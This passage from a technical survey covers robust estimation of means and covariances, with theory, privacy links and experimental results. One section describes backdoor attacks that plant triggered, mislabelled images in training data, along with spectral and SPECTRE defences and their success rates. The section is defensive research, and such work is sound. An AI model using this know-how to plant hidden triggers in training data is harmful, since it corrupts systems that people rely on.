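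The adversary could try to hide this by choosing the outliers' other coordinates to cancel the product, but it cannot do so for every pair. The inner products among m vectors, including each vector with itself, add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which is never negative. If each vector has squared length of order d, the cancellation therefore averages at most about d/m per pair. For m = εN this is d/(εN), which is much less than 1/ε when N is well above d.

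Outliers can also distort the covariance used for rescaling, making clean pairs look suspicious. Duchi and colleagues prove that the number of clean samples in S stays of order (ε + ε²d)N, up to logarithms. This is a small fraction of the data when ε is well below 1/√d, and a small set of clean samples contributes only a small share of the variance in any direction. Most of the score in step 4 therefore comes from outliers, and each round removes more outliers than clean samples on average.

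The method fails completely when ε exceeds 1/√d. For ε = 0.1, outliers can account for a constant share of the variance at a distance of about 3, where their inner products are about 10. These are too small to distinguish from clean inner products of about ±100. A threshold low enough to catch them would put nearly every clean sample into S.

The expected number of rounds is at most 2εN, or about √d when N is near d and ε is near 1/√d. Each round of matrix multiplications takes about N^ω steps, which gives the total time of (N + d)^(ω + 1/2). The exponent is 2.75, because OpenAI's proofs of October and November 2026 together show that ω = 9/4. For N near 10,000, that would be about 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10²⁵⁰ for the sum-of-squares estimator.

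Logarithms spoil this comparison at moderate sizes. The error bound is of order

log N × (ε√d + √(d/N)).

If the constant is 1 and d = 10,000, an error of 1/2 takes about 5 × 10⁷ samples, which is half of d², and ε can be at most about 0.00014. The bound may well be pessimistic, but as stated it gives an advantage only in much higher dimensions.

The table compares the requirements for a constant error at d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. Some of the theorems may not apply at ε = 0.1, because they require ε to be below an unstated constant.

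| Method | Samples | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix depth | d | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | exponential |
| Inner products, Duchi and colleagues | d | 10⁴, at the limit | no guarantee | (N + d)^(ω + 1/2) |
| Low-degree lower bound, larger term | ε²d² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | none |
| Higher powers, Diakonikolas and colleagues, γ = 0.1 | ε²d^2.2 + d^1.1 | 9 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10⁶ | N^O(1/γ) |
| Fourth moments, 2018 | εd² | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | polynomial |
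| Filters on lifted samples | d² | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | near matrix multiplication |

At ε = 0.1 the higher powers save less than a factor of two over the fourth moments, because d^0.2 is already 6.3.

### Heavy tails

Duchi and colleagues also treat data known only to have a k-th moment in every direction that is bounded relative to the variance, for some k ≥ 4. A few clean samples may then be extremely long, so the algorithm first sets to zero every sample that is too long relative to the covariance of the whole dataset. Outliers can inflate that covariance and keep some long clean samples from being set to zero, but the proof shows that these are few enough to count as extra corruption.

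About d samples are again enough, up to logarithmic factors, but ε must be below about d^−(1/2 + 1/k). Inner products between heavy-tailed samples can be larger than √d by a factor of about N^(1/k), so outliers must stand out more to be detected. For d = 10,000, the limit on ε is 0.001 when k = 4 and about 0.003 when k = 8, compared with 0.01 for subgaussian data.

For larger ε, Duchi and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can use substantially fewer than d² samples on such data. The 2024 certificate does not settle this, because its proof compares the data with Gaussian data and so requires subgaussian tails. Even for subgaussian data, no known polynomial-time algorithm uses only about d samples when ε is well above 1/√d, and the lower bounds suggest that none exists.

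### When a good condition number replaces extra samples

Some problems require an estimate of Σ only as an intermediate step. In linear regression, the data are pairs of a vector X and a number y = θᵀX + noise, and the task is to estimate θ well enough to predict y. Rescaling X by an estimate of Σ lets algorithms handle any condition number κ, but this step seems to take at least about ε²d² samples if the adversary can corrupt both X and y. Rescaling is unnecessary if Σ is already close to a multiple of the identity, so a bound on κ could replace the extra samples.

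Robust gradient descent tolerates less corruption as the condition number κ of Σ grows. At the current guess θ′, a clean sample's gradient has mean Σ(θ′ − θ), which the algorithm estimates with a robust mean estimator. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1, the estimator's error is of order √ε‖θ′ − θ‖. But this mean can be κ times shorter than θ′ − θ, so the relative error can reach order κ√ε. The descent makes progress only if the relative error is below a constant, so ε must be below about 1/κ², which is 0.01 for κ = 10.

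Measuring errors relative to Σ relaxes the condition to ε below about 1/κ, or 0.1 in the example. Until 2026, fast algorithms that worked under this relaxed condition used about d²/ε³ samples. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* reduces this to about d/ε⁴ with an algorithm that runs in time Nd√κ/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Its prediction error is of order σ√(εκ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

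With κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, that error is about 0.3σ, compared with 0.05σ for methods that estimate Σ from d²/ε² samples. The new bound is smaller than d²/ε² only when d exceeds 1/ε², so it saves samples in high dimensions and at moderate corruption. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, both bounds equal 10¹². At ε = 0.1, the new bound is 10⁸ and d²/ε² is 10¹⁰.

The same paper gives evidence, in the statistical query model, that reaching an error well below σ√(εκ) takes about d² samples when κ and ε are constant. When εκ is large and N is below ε²d², no known efficient algorithm provably predicts better than setting all coefficients to zero.

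### Why private estimation needs small ε

An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of its output. In the strict form, with privacy parameter ρ, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ρ. Changing εN records then changes probabilities by at most a factor of e^(ρεN). If the algorithm gives a bad estimate on clean data with probability β, it does so on the corrupted data with probability at most βe^(ρεN). So it is automatically robust to any ε somewhat below

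log(1/β) / (ρN).

A looser form of privacy allows an additional change of δ in the probabilities, and log(1/δ) then limits ε in the same way.

In this formula ε is usually much smaller than a constant. With ρ = 1, N = 10⁶ and β = 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.00001. It reaches 0.01, which is 1/√d for d = 10,000, only if β is as small as e^(−10,000). Lower bounds for constant ε therefore give little information about private algorithms with realistic failure probabilities. The number of samples a private algorithm needs for an extremely small failure probability depends on how the sample requirement changes as ε goes from 1/√d to a constant.

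Diakonikolas and colleagues use this link for private mean estimation when Σ is unknown and error is measured relative to Σ. If their low-degree bound, suitably adapted, holds for all fast algorithms, then for ρ = 1 and β = δ = e^(−d), a fast private algorithm with constant error needs at least about d^1.25 samples, or 100,000 for d = 10,000. Without a time limit, order d samples are enough.

Sum-of-squares estimators can also be used to construct private algorithms. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mechanism that picks each possible output with a probability that falls exponentially with a score, which is roughly the number of records that would have to change for the output to become a good estimate. Changing one record changes the score by at most one, so the output distribution is private. Computing the score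 exactly would require solving a robust estimation problem by exhaustive search, but a sum-of-squares relaxation makes it computable in polynomial time. According to Anderson and colleagues, it is unclear whether filters can be adapted in the same way.

For prediction error α, their regression algorithm needs about

d²/α² + d/(αρ) + d log(R√L)/ρ

samples, up to logarithms and the dependence on β, where R bounds the length of θ and L the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The statistical query bound for robust regression implies that fast algorithms cannot avoid the d² term if β has to be exponentially small in N, because such an algorithm is robust to a constant fraction of outliers. For larger β the forced robustness is weaker, and that argument no longer rules out private algorithms with fewer than d² samples.

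## How the algorithms perform on synthetic and real data

Most of the sample sizes and running times in the earlier sections come from theorems, with the constants set to 1. On a dataset of ordinary size, the constants can matter more than the exponents, and researchers learn them by running the algorithms. They have tested the filter, entropy scores and several older estimators, mostly in fewer than a thousand dimensions.

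### The filter on synthetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter in 2017 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. To test mean estimation, they drew clean samples in 100 to 400 dimensions, with the all-ones vector as the true mean and identity covariance. They took 1,000 samples per dimension and made 10 per cent of the data outliers. Half the outliers had random coordinates of 0 or 1, and the rest were zero except in the first two coordinates, so no outlier in either group was obvious.

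The experiments compared the filter with the sample mean, the deletion of distant points, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the samples), the recursive method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and RANSAC, which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit. The filter and the recursive method had far smaller errors than the other four methods, whose errors grew with the dimension. The filter's error was the smallest, almost equal to that of the mean of the clean samples alone.

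Diakonikolas and colleagues tested covariance estimation in 10 to 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.05 and 200 samples per dimension. In one setting, Σ was the identity and every outlier was the zero vector. In the other, one variance was much larger than the rest, and the outliers varied widely in a random direction. The excess error is the relative Frobenius error of the estimate minus that of the sample covariance of the clean samples. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 10⁻⁴, while the recursive method's was between 0.1 and 2. The sample covariance of all the data, deleting distant points, and a RANSAC version of the minimum volume ellipsoid did much worse, and their errors grew with the dimension.

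These excesses are tiny, so the filter did almost as well as an estimator that knew which samples were clean. But with d = 100 and 20,000 samples, even the clean sample covariance has a relative Frobenius error of about 0.7. Reaching an error of ε takes about d²/ε² samples, or four million here. The test therefore could not show whether the filter's error settles near ε log(1/ε), about 0.15, because the sampling error was nearly five times as large.

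Memory limits kept the covariance tests small, since a lifted covariance matrix takes up 0.8 GB for d = 100 and 12.8 GB for d = 200. Diakonikolas and colleagues published no table of running times because they were testing accuracy and had not optimised their code. They report that the filter always took about as long as competing algorithms with comparable error, and often less time.

### Why the thresholds needed tuning

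The covariance filter's smallest threshold can be too high to remove outliers at the origin, as it was for the earlier outliers at ±5. For d = 100, the quadratic polynomial that measures squared length puts every outlier more than seven standard deviations from the clean samples, so a histogram would easily reveal them. But for ε = 0.05, the lowest cutoff that the proof allows is about 31 standard deviations. The gap between outliers and clean samples grows like √d, so the filter as written could not remove these outliers in fewer than about 2,000 dimensions. Depending on the constant in its stopping test, it would either accept the corrupted covariance or fail to find a usable cutoff.

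Diakonikolas and colleagues changed the algorithm to measure projected distances from the median instead of the mean, which the outliers may have shifted, and to choose the tail limit from the data. In practice, only the exponential term of the limit, C₁ exp(−C₂T), mattered. The best C₂ varied with the dimension, so their code searches for a value at which one round removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. This heuristic improved accuracy drastically, but it needs ε as an input and has not been proved to work.

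### A map of Europe

The same paper includes a test on real data. In 2008, John Novembre and colleagues reduced the genetic data of about 1,400 Europeans to its first two principal components. When they plotted each person as a point, coloured by country, the points formed a recognisable map of Europe.

Diakonikolas and colleagues randomly rotated a 20-dimensional version of the data and added outliers whose coordinates were small non-negative multiples of 1/24. They estimated the covariance by several methods and projected the people onto the top two components of each estimate. The outliers ruined the map. Deleting distant points, RANSAC and three methods for robust principal component analysis all failed to restore it. Two of these three ran on a subsample because their semidefinite programs were impractical above about 100 data points. The filter recovered most of the map, and the recursive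 method recovered a somewhat more skewed version.

The filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and a method that looks for small groups far from the rest cannot tell a small population from an error. The test is also weaker than it looks because the results were judged by eye and the outliers formed a single cluster in only 20 dimensions, which is an easier case than the adversarial corruption the theorems allow.

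### Entropy scores as an outlier detector

Dong and colleagues did not test their full estimator. They scored every point once and measured how often a random outlier scored higher than a random clean point, so that guessing gives 0.5. They used three kinds of data:

- 128-dimensional Gaussian samples with outliers along several axes;
- 100-dimensional word vectors from a Sherlock Holmes novel, with words from Wikipedia articles as outliers;
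- about 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, some 500 of which had a pixel set to a fixed value.

Entropy scores outperformed both squared length and the top eigenvector on all three datasets over a wide range of the parameter α, and α = 4 worked well on each. On the synthetic data, the advantage over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions. Methods based on distances to nearest neighbours failed on this data because the outliers lay in tight clusters, closer to their neighbours than clean points were to theirs.

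But before scoring the words and the photographs, Dong and colleagues rescaled the data with a covariance estimated from separate clean data, such as another passage of the novel. A robust estimator has no such clean data. Without rescaling, on a benchmark of internet advertisements with 10 per cent outliers, the entropy score reached only 0.626. The distance from the mean reached 0.723 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.855, because those outliers were individually far from other points.

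*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson, 2025) compares methods for estimating the mean when samples are scarce. Several robust methods, including entropy scoring, improved on the sample mean for Gaussian data with known covariance. With some modifications, their error was typically close to that of the mean of the clean samples, even with very few samples. Anderson also published the methods as a Python library.

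### Poisoned training data

Robust covariance estimates have been used to defend neural networks against backdoor attacks. An attacker adds a few images with a trigger, such as one pixel of a fixed colour, to the training set under the wrong label. The trained network then gives that label to any image with the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) showed that the poisoned images tend to detectably affect the covariance of the network's representations, the vectors that an inner layer computes from the images. A defender can project these vectors onto the top eigenvector of their covariance and delete the images with the most extreme projections. This fails when the clean images produce more variance in some other direction than the poisoned images produce in theirs.

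*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimated the clean covariance with the 2017 filter and rescaled the data by it before computing entropy scores. The method deleted 1.5 times as many images as were assumed to be poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 tests each label had 5,000 clean images, but the representations had d = 4,096 dimensions, and d² is about 17 million. So the method first projected the data onto k principal components, with k at most about 100. No fixed k worked in every test. In the worst case, the method removed none of the poisoned images with k = 20 and 4 per cent with k = 100. Choosing the k with the highest average entropy score removed at least 87 per cent, and 98 per cent on average.

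The table shows how many poisoned images were removed using entropy scores after three kinds of preparation. The triggers were a single pixel, periodic patterns, or a watermark on images altered by a generative network.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No rescaling | Rescaled by sample covariance | Rescaled by robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
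| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Watermark, generated images | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

With 125 poisoned training images and a one-pixel trigger, the undefended network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 63 per cent of images containing the trigger. Retraining on data cleaned by SPECTRE reduced this rate to zero. With the top-eigenvector defence, the rate was 83 per cent because that defence had removed only clean images.

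Rescaling by the sample covariance does worse because it gives the whole dataset, outliers included, variance 1 in every direction, so the top eigenvector is arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) adapts SPECTRE to models that many devices train without pooling their data. It gives an example in which the poisoned share never falls if the defender skips the rescaling or uses a non-robust covariance estimate.

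SPECTRE performed less well outside its main tests. Hayase and colleagues tried nine further pairs of true and false labels. With three trigger pixels and 125 poisoned images, the defence removed fewer than half the poisoned images for five of the pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, it removed only one of the 125, and the backdoor still worked on 67 per cent of test images. They suspect that the network had already merged the two kinds of image before the layer they examined, in which case a better covariance estimate would not help. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a newer attack on training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE caught the attack in some settings but could not separate the poisoned samples in a test on CIFAR-10, and the paper describes the defence as unreliable.

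### Few samples and very long outliers

He and Yan (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Clipped Covariance Estimation with a Data-Driven Tail-Energy Criterion*, ran a stress test with d = 200 and 400 samples. Five eigenvalues of Σ were 11 and the rest were 1. The clean samples were heavy-tailed, built from lognormal variables, and the other 5 per cent were Gaussian outliers with covariance cΣ. Their estimator, QTES, chooses a radius from the data and shrinks any longer sample to that length. The table gives the spectral norm of Σ̂ − Σ divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, along with running times on clean lognormal data.

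| Estimator | c = 1 | c = 25 | c = 100 | c = 400 | Seconds per fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 0.59 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 56 | 0.0004 |
| Sample covariance with shrinkage | 0.48 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 54 | 0.008 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| QTES | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Clipping, with the clean scale known | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0007 |
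| Entry-by-entry Huber estimate (3 trials) | 0.31 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 30 | 418 |

The minimum covariance determinant takes nearly 2,000 times as long to compute as the sample covariance, though still less than a second at this size. It is also a little less accurate on clean Gaussian data, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.35 for the sample covariance.

These outliers are inflated Gaussians rather than points chosen by an adversary. For c = 400 they are about 20 times as long as a typical clean sample, so any rule based on length can catch them. An adversary could instead put the same 20 points at an ordinary length, about 16, along one direction of variance 1. Clipping would barely change them, and the error would be about 1.1, nearly three times that of QTES in the table. The comparison does not include the filter or entropy scoring.

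The error measure is also lenient. With two samples per dimension, the sample covariance overestimates the variance in the worst direction by about 190 per cent, even on clean Gaussian data. The error looks small only because it is divided by the largest eigenvalue.

### Which savings appear at ordinary sizes

Avoiding the lifted covariance matrix greatly reduces computation in modest dimensions. For k = 100 and 5,000 samples, forming that matrix takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, while each implicit product with a vector takes about 5 × 10⁷. This saving does not depend on fast matrix multiplication. Hayase and colleagues implemented the 2017 filter this way and report that it ran several orders of magnitude faster and used much less memory. All the defences in their experiments, including the rival ones, took about 200 hours on a single processor core.

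For entropy scores, the approximation by random projections and a low-degree polynomial also works in practice. Computing the scores exactly requires storing and exponentiating a d × d matrix, and Dong and colleagues could do this in about 1,000 dimensions. With the approximation, they reached 8,192 dimensions using ordinary matrix multiplication. The reduction in rounds is harder to see in that test because the outliers lay along 12 or 15 directions, so a plain filter might need about 15 rounds, far fewer than the worst case of 8,192.

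None of these measurements reflect the smaller exponents of the 2019 and 2020 covariance algorithms. Hayase and colleagues cite both as faster than the 2017 filter but ran the filter. The 2019 algorithm, by Cheng and colleagues, depends on a type of solver for packing and covering problems that Dong and colleagues described that year as not yet practical.
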